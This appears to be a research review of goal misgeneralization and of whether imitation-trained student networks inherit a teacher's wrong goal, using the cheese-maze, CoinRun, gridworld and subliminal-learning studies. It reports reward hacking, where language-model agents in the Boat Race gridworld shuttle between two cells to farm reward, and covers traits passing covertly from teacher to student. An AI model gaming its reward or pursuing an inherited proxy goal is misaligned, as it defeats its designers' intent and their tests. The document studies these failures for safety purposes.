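# Testing whether distilled students inherit a teacher's wrong goal in toy environments

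## Wrong goals, imitation and the question about students

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In the standard small example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent, drawn as a mouse, for reaching a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse still found its way through the mazes, but it ignored the cheese and ran to the upper right corner. If a second network learns to move through mazes by imitating this mouse, it is not obvious where that network will go when the cheese moves, or why.

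The mouse's *policy* is the neural network that takes in the current picture of the maze and gives a probability for each possible move. The *reward* is the number the environment returns after a move. The *training distribution* consists of mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the *test distribution* consists of mazes with the cheese anywhere. The *intended goal* is what the training reward is given for, in this case reaching the cheese. Reaching the corner is a *proxy goal* because it calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

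The reward was correct, since it was given only for reaching the cheese, but the mazes never distinguished between the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity. A maze with the cheese in the corner is a non-distinguishing level. A maze where going to the corner can reduce reward is a distinguishing level. The usual way to make one is to put the cheese somewhere else, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does in its own version of the cheese maze.

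An agent can also have a *capability failure* in a new maze, meaning that it does nothing competent at all. For example, a policy that had memorised only one route, from a fixed start to cheese in a fixed place, would get stuck or wander as soon as the start moved. Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a capability failure, because an agent that navigates well can use its skill to reach very bad states, while a stuck agent can only cause accidents.

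*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it. "The mouse's goal is the corner" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour across many mazes, and formal tests exist for deciding when such a pattern should be called a goal. The definition covers any learning system, not only agents trained on reward, so it can also be applied to an imitator.

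Shah and colleagues, however, infer the intended goal from the scoring function used in training. For an imitator, that function measures agreement with the agent it imitates, so a network that copies the mouse in going to an empty corner counts as having generalized perfectly. Its goal is wrong only by the standard of the reward that trained the mouse, which is the relevant standard if the worry is that a fault passes from one network to the next.

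### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The mouse begins with an untrained network, so its early moves are close to random. Each trial ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time, and the *return* of a trial is the sum of its rewards. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and a trial lasts at most 200 steps. An agent that reaches the goal on its sixth step therefore has a return of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while one that never reaches it has a return of −20.

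A *policy-gradient* method turns these outcomes into changes to the network's weights, written θ. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe the method, the weights move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here s_t is the state at step t (for the mouse, the picture of the maze), a_t is the move the policy made there, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy assigned to that move. A_t, the *advantage*, estimates how much better the trial went after the move than trials usually go from that state. The update makes the move more probable in similar states when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Dividing the sum by N averages over a batch of N recorded steps.

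Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of this method that discourages large changes to the policy in each round. PPO alternates between running the current policy for a while and making several passes of updates over the recorded steps. Repeated passes over the same data can wreck a policy, so PPO takes the ratio of each recorded move's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the mouse turned right at some junction half the time and the turn led to more reward than expected, raising the probability of turning right above 0.6 would not improve the objective any further in that round.

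As long as the cheese is in the corner, a policy that heads for the cheese earns exactly the same return as one that heads for the corner. Which policy training produces then depends on the *inductive biases* of the network and the algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution they reach most readily. Shah and colleagues add that it also depends on accidents such as the random initial weights. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a policy may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy relies on simpler features or gives feedback more often.

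### Learning from demonstrations

A student trained by imitation receives no reward. It learns from a *teacher*, an agent already trained on reward, whose weights are kept fixed. The teacher runs through a set of mazes, and researchers record the picture and the teacher's response at each step. The student is usually a newly initialised network, according to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It learns to predict the response from the picture by ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train networks to label photographs.

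Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, introduced the method for game-playing agents and wrote down several losses, two of which matter here. The plainer one is the cross-entropy on the teacher's actions:

$$L_{\text{action}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_T}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_T \mid s)\right]$$

The student's loss is small when it gives high probability to the action a_T that the record shows for the state s. The symbol d_T stands for the distribution of states that the teacher visits. The alternative uses *soft labels*, the teacher's full action probabilities π_T in place of the single action it took, and measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

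$$L_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_T}\left[\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right]$$

This is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise. (The teachers of Rusu and colleagues were networks that output an estimated value for each action and had no probabilities to copy, so a softmax function first turned the values into probabilities. A PPO teacher outputs probabilities anyway.)

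For example, suppose that at a junction the teacher turns right with probability 0.9 and goes up with probability 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the record shows a right turn, the action loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and that label pushes the student towards always turning right. The KL divergence is about 0.23, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, including the 0.1 chance of going up.

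How much this matters depends on how the action labels are produced. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the cross-entropy to the soft labels equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's own probabilities, which the student cannot change. So if the recorded actions are random draws from the teacher's probabilities, the two losses have the same ideal solution, since over many visits to the junction a tenth of the labels will be "up". If the record holds only the teacher's highest-rated action, as it does for the action loss of Rusu and colleagues, the ideal student always turns right and the rest of the teacher's preferences are lost. Even with random draws, a soft label provides in one visit what action labels provide only over many, and in randomly generated mazes the student may never see the same picture twice.

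Papers differ on whether to give both methods the same name. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses "imitation learning" only when the learner receives just the chosen action, and calls training on a teacher network's outputs distillation. Both kinds of student are imitation-trained in the sense that matters here, because they learn from what a teacher does and never from the reward for that behaviour.

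### Whose states, and what they leave out

Both losses, as written, average over states that the teacher visited. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) that a nearly deterministic teacher passes through a small part of the state space, even if it learned to handle much more. A mouse that always takes the right turning never enters the dead ends, so its student gets no labels there. One wrong turn puts the student somewhere it wasn't trained, where another mistake is more likely. Song and Zheng show that in the worst case, for a fixed small rate of error on the teacher's states, the accumulated penalty can grow with the square of the trial's length.

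The remedy is to train the student on the states it reaches itself, labelling each one with what the teacher would do there. The losses keep their form, except that the distribution of states the student visits replaces d_T. The DAgger algorithm brought this idea into imitation learning, and its descendants in language modelling are called *on-policy distillation*.

Training on its own states gives the mouse's student labels in the dead ends, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes. But the dead ends are in the same mazes, with the cheese in the same corner, so the way out of each one leads towards both. More of these states will make the student more competent, but none will give it an example where the cheese is away from the corner.

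The natural comparison is a *reward-trained student*, a network of the same design that learns by reinforcement learning on the same mazes, without the teacher. It differs from the imitator in several ways. It always learns on states it reaches itself. It gets a score for what happened and has to work out which moves were good, whereas the imitator gets a label for every move. It can also discover behaviour that the teacher never showed. On corner-cheese mazes, the reward and the demonstrations are still ambiguous in the same way, since each fits both goals. If the cheese is elsewhere in some of the student's training mazes, the reward favours going to the cheese, while the demonstrations of a corner-running teacher lead to the corner.

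### Three possible students

Suppose a student is trained on the corner-running mouse's moves in mazes with the cheese in the upper right corner, and the cheese is then moved. The student may have inherited the teacher's goal, in which case it will run competently to the upper right corner, even from new starting points and through new arrangements of walls. Inheritance in the strict sense is *transmission*, which means that the student has the goal because this particular teacher had it. If so, a student trained in the same way on a cheese-seeking mouse would pursue the cheese. This second prediction is harder to believe when both teachers take the same paths through the training mazes, because any difference between the two students would have to come from finer details of the record, such as the soft labels.

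The student may instead have copied only which turn the teacher makes at each pattern of nearby walls, perhaps with a general drift up and to the right. In mazes much like the recorded ones, the student would be hard to distinguish from the mouse. Elsewhere the copied turns would no longer form a route, and the student would get stuck or wander, reaching the corner or the cheese only by luck. This is a capability failure, and it should depend more on how unfamiliar the maze is than on where the cheese is.

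The student may instead settle on a goal of its own. The record it learns from fits several goals, and its inductive biases and initial weights may decide between them, much as the mouse's did. Such a student would be competent in new mazes, but its destination would not depend on the teacher's. It could go to the cheese, or to some feature of the mazes that nobody had thought of. It could also go to the corner, because similar networks may resolve the same ambiguity in the same way. This *shared bias* weakens the most obvious test, which is to see whether the student runs to the empty corner, because it could do so whether it took the goal from its teacher or arrived at it separately. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change the teacher and see whether the student changes, or train students without a teacher and see where they go.

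These are pure cases, but a real student may well be a mixture, pursuing a goal in most mazes and following a copied habit in unusual ones.

### Why students matter

Imitation of reward-trained models is now a common way to make reasoning models, the language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to build the reasoning ability of the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with it. That is close to the action loss, with words in place of moves. For its smaller models, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports replacing a four-stage training process, two stages of which were reinforcement learning, with distillation from the outputs of larger models, at a tenth of the computing time. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes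 further. More than ten specialist teachers, each trained on reward in a field such as mathematics or coding, serve to train a single student, with a KL loss computed on text that the student itself has written. (The divergence runs the other way round from the formula above, so it mainly penalises the student for doing things its teachers would hardly ever do.)

With the mouse, an experimenter knows the teacher's wrong goal in advance and can test the student for it by moving the cheese. Nobody has a list of the proxy goals that language model teachers might have picked up, so nobody can simply check their students for them. Generalizing from the mouse to language models is also hard because the mouse's student starts from random weights, whereas a small language model has been trained on a lot of text before distillation and may already have dispositions of its own.

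Still, the comparison bears on the general question of where goal-directed behaviour comes from. If students trained only to predict moves run competently to a fixed destination in mazes unlike any in their training data, then a student can acquire goal-directed behaviour by imitating a goal-directed agent, without being optimized for reward itself. If they fail where reward-trained students of the same design on the same mazes succeed, that suggests the difference comes from the reward, or from the practice that reward training gives students in states their own actions lead to.

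The answers also call for different precautions. If students inherit the teacher's goal, a fault found in one teacher is a reason to suspect every model trained on its outputs, and fixing the teacher before distillation prevents the fault in all of them. If students only copy the teacher's surface behavior, they are less likely to pursue a wrong goal competently, but they are unreliable in new situations. If students form their own goals, we learn little about a student from its teacher passing every test. The student would need separate tests in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behavior.

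## Environments in which the teacher's wrong goal is known

A test of inheritance needs a teacher whose wrong goal the experimenter already knows. Most of the environments described here provide one the way the corner maze does, with training levels that fit two goals and test levels where those goals lead to different behavior. The environments differ in how firmly the teacher learns the wrong goal, how closely an experimenter can control the levels, and whether they can also produce a teacher with the intended goal, which the test needs for comparison.

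### Coins, corners and keys

The corner maze is one of four environments that Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade games with randomly generated levels. The agents see only the pixels on the screen. They trained on 100,000 different levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a few routes. Training took 200 million steps, about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

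In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of the level and must run and jump past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was in a random reachable place. The trained agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

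This behaviour fits at least two wrong goals, moving right and reaching the end wall, because both lead to the same actions in an ordinary level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, so "move right" describes the policy's goal better.

PPO also trains a *critic*, a second output of the network that estimates how much reward remains, and the critic had learned a different proxy. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In the runs with the permeable wall, they peaked just before the agent passed through. A student trained on the agent's moves or action probabilities is not trained on the critic's estimates, so the goal it could inherit is "move right".

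It is hard to measure how often a CoinRun agent pursues the wrong goal, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and an agent that ignores coins still picks up many of them. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts.

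In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their agent with a policy that picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The random policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and a normally trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. They note that their score differs considerably from the one Langosco and colleagues reported, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed having used a different baseline. Their paper promotes their company's training method, but the two percentages don't depend on it.

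The random baseline policy runs into lava and monsters, so skill alone could explain the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points, which is how Armstrong and colleagues interpret it. The invisible-coin baseline is meant to represent an equally skilled agent that can't see the coin, so the gap there suggests that the coin slightly influences the trained agent. Either way, a student that collects the coin in 59% of levels might have a goal, or it might just always press right. Watching what an agent does when a coin is within easy reach is more informative. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is visible behind the agent.

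The wrong goal is clearer in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues also tested how much it depends on the cheese always being in the same place. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and made the region larger from one training run to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

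In keys and chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could did well. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is much vaguer than "go to the corner".

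### Levels that separate two goals

So far "distinguishing" has meant roughly that the cheese is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives exact definitions. Write ℓ for a level, π for a policy, R for the intended goal and R̃ for the proxy goal, both expressed as reward functions. V^R(π; ℓ) is the return that π can expect in ℓ under R, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if

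$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\ell)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\ell)$$

In words, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level never gives an agent a reason to stop pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is C-distinguishing, for some number C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal satisfies

$$V^{R}(\pi;\ell)\;<\;\max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\ell)-C$$

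so that it falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than C. With C = 0, every level belongs to exactly one of the two classes. With a larger C, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there costs something but not much.

The cheese maze shows why the size of the loss matters. In this version, reaching the cheese on step d gives a return of 0.999^(d−1). If the cheese is 20 steps away, a mouse that goes straight to it gets about 0.98. A mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on step 40 gets about 0.96, while one that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0. If both of these detouring mice take a shortest path to the corner, both are pursuing the corner optimally. A level counts as distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses a lot of return, so this level counts even though a particular corner-seeking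 mouse might lose almost nothing.

The definitions are also deliberately asymmetric. They depend on whether the reward can discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy, but not on whether an agent pursuing the intended goal would do badly under the proxy.

This leads to a theorem about the teacher. Suppose that a share α of its training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, while in deployment the share is β, which is larger. Suppose also that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 then states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and for which

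$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\;<\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

where Λ_train and Λ_deploy are the distributions of levels in training and deployment. The policy looks good enough in training, and in deployment it competently does the wrong thing.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy optimally in every level and, in each distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than C. The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, by definition. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For example, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, ε is 0.02,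 C is 0.9 and every deployment level is distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.9 in deployment.

If none of the training levels are distinguishing, the theorem holds even for ε = 0, so further optimization on the same levels cannot rule out a proxy-seeking policy. But the theorem shows only that training could accept a misgeneralizing policy. It doesn't account for the inductive biases that determine which of the acceptable policies training produces, and it doesn't directly apply to students trained by imitation, since they don't maximize return.

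### How rare the distinguishing levels have to be

To find out what training does in practice, the same paper introduces three gridworlds modelled on the Procgen environments. In each, a mouse moves through a 13×13 layout with a border that makes the full grid 15×15. Each otherwise empty square becomes a wall with probability 25%, and a level lasts at most 128 steps. The network's input is a stack of yes-or-no grids, one marking the walls, another the mouse, and so on, rather than an image, which could hide an object or blur its colour when downscaled.

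The first world, Cheese in the Corner, is the same corner maze, except that it uses the top left corner instead of the top right. In its distinguishing levels, the cheese is in a random free square.

In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, and reaching either object ends the level. Only the cheese gives a reward. In non-distinguishing levels the cheese is on the dish, and in distinguishing levels the generator places them independently. The wrong goal is to reach the dish. The network receives the maze as grids of yes-or-no values, which would not by themselves favour the dish over the cheese. The designers therefore marked the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one, which makes the dish easier for the network to learn from and gives a clearer case of misgeneralization.

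The third world is a version of keys and chests. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests count as non-distinguishing, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing. Both labels are approximate. If all the useless keys lie on the best route to the chests, the mouse loses nothing by collecting them. Even with few keys, a mouse that collects them too eagerly might do worse in some layouts. To compute the best possible return for a single level, the researchers had to compare 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests.

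The experimenter sets the distinguishing share of the teacher's training levels, which is the probability that a new training level comes from the distinguishing generator rather than the non-distinguishing one. The researchers varied it from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. They used the ordinary method, training agents with PPO on fresh levels from the fixed mix, and tested them on distinguishing levels.

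In Cheese in the Corner and in keys and chests, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. At lower shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned high returns under the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had not failed to learn. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, but they tried no smaller share above zero. A share of zero can be used to produce a misgeneralizing teacher, but the share that prevents misgeneralization evidently depends on the environment, so an experiment that varies the share has to find its own threshold.

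The change at the threshold is gradual. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers kept the walls and starting position fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with a larger distinguishing share succeeded with more of these positions. A teacher near the threshold may therefore go for the cheese in some positions and ignore it in others, and anyone who describes such a teacher as having "the corner goal" will misjudge its students too.

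Training on levels chosen for *regret*, the paper's main proposal, is another way to get a teacher with the intended goal. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. An algorithm estimates this gap and repeatedly trains the policy on the levels where it is largest. For a mouse that runs to the corner, those are levels with the cheese somewhere else. In Cheese in the Corner, when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the underlying mix, all the regret-based methods produced agents that seek the cheese, while ordinary training still produced agents that run to the corner. Two teachers with different goals can therefore come from the same level generators at the same settings, although they will have trained on different selections of levels.

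The generators' random walls sometimes seal off the cheese completely, which matters more for students than for teachers. If the cheese is away from the corner but out of reach, every policy gets a return of zero, so the level is non-distinguishing. A reward-trained student learns nothing from it about which goal to pursue. But a corner-running teacher may still run to the corner, and an imitation-trained student would then see it go there even without cheese. An experimenter who wants training levels that give no hint of the teacher's goal should therefore remove such levels, even though they satisfy the definition.

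### Colour, shape and chance

In all the environments above except the dish, the agent mistakes a place, a direction or a useful step for the goal. The fourth Procgen environment of Langosco and colleagues tests a choice between two visible features. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to favour either shape or colour. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Calling this misgeneralization assumes that the designer wanted lines. The training reward fits "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well, and nothing in the maze makes either one the more natural reading, whereas in the corner maze the cheese is the natural goal.

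Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour was consistent across random seeds in all their experiments. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's initial weights and its sequence of levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this preference much more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that shrinking the image before it reaches the network made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about 20% of the time. So they built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

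The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one on 1,000 levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several showed no preference and were just as good at getting through the mazes. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

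The likely explanation is how images encode colour. A screen makes yellow from red and green, which the network receives as separate channels. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel, or both, and all of these work equally well in training. An agent that relies on red will hardly detect a green line. With a plain black background, the agents divided roughly evenly between red lines and green lines, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines predicted its choice between the red line and the yellow gem reasonably well (R² = 0.56). The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore seems to be mostly an arbitrary choice of channel, which can change with the seed.

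Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trains a handful of teachers probably wouldn't get such an agent, but might get one without knowing it.

Brown and Young systematically tested how agents choose between colour and shape. Their agents move through 8×8 mazes, seen as colour images, towards an object with a fixed colour and shape. Three training colours (black, red and blue) and four training shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) give 12 possible targets. The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on a single target, and the other 96 trained on one target and then a second, but effects of the first goal persisted. For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which gives 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes,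 and they recorded which object it reached first, if any. The choices were mostly coherent enough to summarise by giving each object a score.

Shape usually outweighed colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem suggested, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to the agents' choices, the cross had a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and the diamond 3.5. Black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest colour. "Shape beats colour" is therefore an average over particular shapes and colours, as this network represents them. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed. Testing many combinations compensates for this in the averages, but it does not show whether a second agent trained on the red diamond would also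 prefer red.

Some agents don't have one clear wrong goal. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain why an agent chose one of them on a given occasion. They suggest that small details of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, and they tried to identify those details. The agents without a preference in the yellow-line mazes and the mice that succeed only when the cheese is in certain positions are consistent with this. Before training any students, an experimenter should therefore record how often the teacher pursues each goal, and in which levels. Without that record, the experimenter can't tell whether a student that goes to the corner in 70% of mazes is a very good copy of a teacher with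 mixed goals or a poor copy of one that always goes to the corner.

### Reward hacking in the AI Safety Gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments from 2017, might be a source of teachers with wrong goals. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on them in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They presented each grid as text, with a list of the possible moves and no explanation of the task. They first tested four models from 2025 without further training, then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments.

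Five of the nine environments pose *specification* problems, in which the reward the agent receives differs from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells to collect the reward from one arrow. Its hidden score was 12.66, while a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length completed laps and scored 48.42. After reinforcement learning, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did the same as GPT-5-mini. Their reward rose to about 22 while their hidden score ended near zero, a gap they had not shown before training.

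This is *reward hacking*: the Boat Race agent does well by its training reward, but that reward is wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the training reward is correct, but the agent does badly by it when the environment changes, as the corner-running mouse does once the cheese moves. The difference also matters for students, because a student that steps back and forth in Boat Race has only reproduced the recorded behavior in the environment where it was recorded. It could do that whether it had inherited a goal or copied a routine, so the result would not help to decide between them.

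In the other four environments, which pose *robustness* problems, the reward matches what the designer wanted. Distributional Shift is most like the cheese maze, because it moves a patch of lava between training and testing. The untrained models mostly did badly. GPT-5-mini averaged about −34, while a good score is around 40. In one failed run, it wrongly concluded it was lined up with the safe gap and moved up into the lava. That is a capability failure, since the model was trying to reach the right place but misread the grid. After reinforcement learning, models of every size did well in this environment.

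The behavior in Island Navigation looks more like a wrong goal. Most of the trained models headed for the water, apparently because they did not distinguish it from the goal, since entering either one ends the episode. But they also scored poorly on the training levels, so this does not count as goal misgeneralization, which requires an agent that has learned to do well in training.

High scores can mislead as well. In an environment that tests whether agents resist being switched off, the Qwen3 model with the best hidden score had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to pick up and walked onto it. None of these cases involves a competent teacher with a known proxy goal. The study does show an easy way to present grids to a language model as text, and the cheese maze could be presented the same way.

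### Which environments suit tests of students

An environment is more useful for testing students if teachers trained with different seeds learn the same wrong goal, if the experimenter can set the exact mix of levels, and if the environment can also produce a teacher with the intended goal. The table compares the environments on these points.

| Environment | Is the wrong goal stable across seeds? | Can the level mix be set exactly? | Can a teacher learn the intended goal? |
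|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Yes on average, if under about 10% of the teacher's levels are distinguishing | Almost; some cheese is out of reach | Yes, with a larger share or regret-based training |
| Cheese on a Dish | Yes on average, if the share is under about 1% | Almost, for the same reason | Yes, in the same ways |
| Corner maze (Procgen) | Reported as consistent | Yes, by placing the cheese | Yes, with random cheese |
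| CoinRun | Reported as consistent | Yes, by placing the coin | Largely, with 2% or more random coins |
| Keys and chests | Yes on average, but the goal is vague | Only roughly | Yes, with enough key-rich levels |
| Yellow-line maze | No; it can change with the seed | Only after choosing line or yellow as the intended goal | Probably, if training includes both objects |
| Coloured shapes | Unknown; one seed per agent | Partly, by adding a second object | Yes, once someone decides which feature matters |

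Cheese in the Corner is the best environment to start with because the teacher's wrong goal is easy to state, a single number sets the mix of levels, and an experimenter can use the same level generators to train a cheese-seeking teacher for comparison. The published curves are averages over seeds, so the experimenter should still test each teacher before using it.

Cheese on a Dish is a close second, and it is better for distinguishing a student that has learned the teacher's goal from one that has only picked up a habit of movement. A student that has only learned to drift up and to the left will often end up in the top left corner, but no such habit will take it to a dish that moves from level to level. But marking the dish in six grids makes the dish easier for every network to learn, including students, so a student could come to prefer it without any influence from its teacher.

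The Procgen corner maze has the same strengths as its gridworld version but needs much more compute per agent. CoinRun ranks below it because its wrong goal, moving right, is so simple that a student that always presses right looks much like one that has inherited the goal, at least until an obstacle requires a different action. Keys and chests is harder to use because both the level labels and the wrong goal are imprecise.

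The mazes with coloured objects come last by these criteria, but the instability of the yellow-line maze could be useful. In the corner maze, a student could go to the corner because of shared bias alone. An experimenter can test for this kind of bias in the yellow-line maze by picking two equally capable teachers that differ only in their seeds, one that prefers the green line and one that prefers the yellow gem, and training several students on each. If the students' preferences follow their teachers', shared bias cannot explain the difference, because both groups have the same network design and train on the same kind of levels.

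## The view that the student inherits the teacher's goal

The corner-running mouse's network must somehow detect the walls, set a destination and use both to choose a move. A student that predicts those moves well in unfamiliar mazes has to do something comparable. If the student has the teacher's design, the easiest way to produce the same outputs may be to develop a similar mechanism, including the part that sets the destination. That mechanism would still send the student to the corner when the cheese moves.

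This argument has a gap. The training levels may not reveal whether the teacher's mechanism heads for the corner or for the cheese, so something else has to transmit that mechanism to the student. It could be the fine detail of the soft labels, such as how the teacher divides probability among moves it rarely makes. It could also be shared initial weights, since the same small change in outputs may then correspond to the same change inside both networks. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that both factors matter.

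### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Subliminal Learning*. In their main experiment, the teacher is a language model instructed to love owls. The researchers have it continue sequences of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune the student, another copy of the same model without the instruction, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

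Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They saw the same pattern with a skill. A Qwen student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

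Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the students hardly picked up the preference. When they added the vector instead of giving the instruction, the students did pick it up. The vector makes the model talk about the animal and also slightly shifts which numbers it writes. Filtering removes mentions of the animal but leaves the shifts in the numbers. A student with the same internals can reproduce those shifts by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the preference. In a different model, the vector for the same animal shifts the numbers differently.

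Something similar could happen with the mouse. A network that heads for corners might split its probability between "up" and "right" slightly differently from one that heads for cheese, even where both moves are equally good. Nobody looking at the record would recognise this as a preference for corners, but a student with the same internals might acquire the preference by matching those probabilities.

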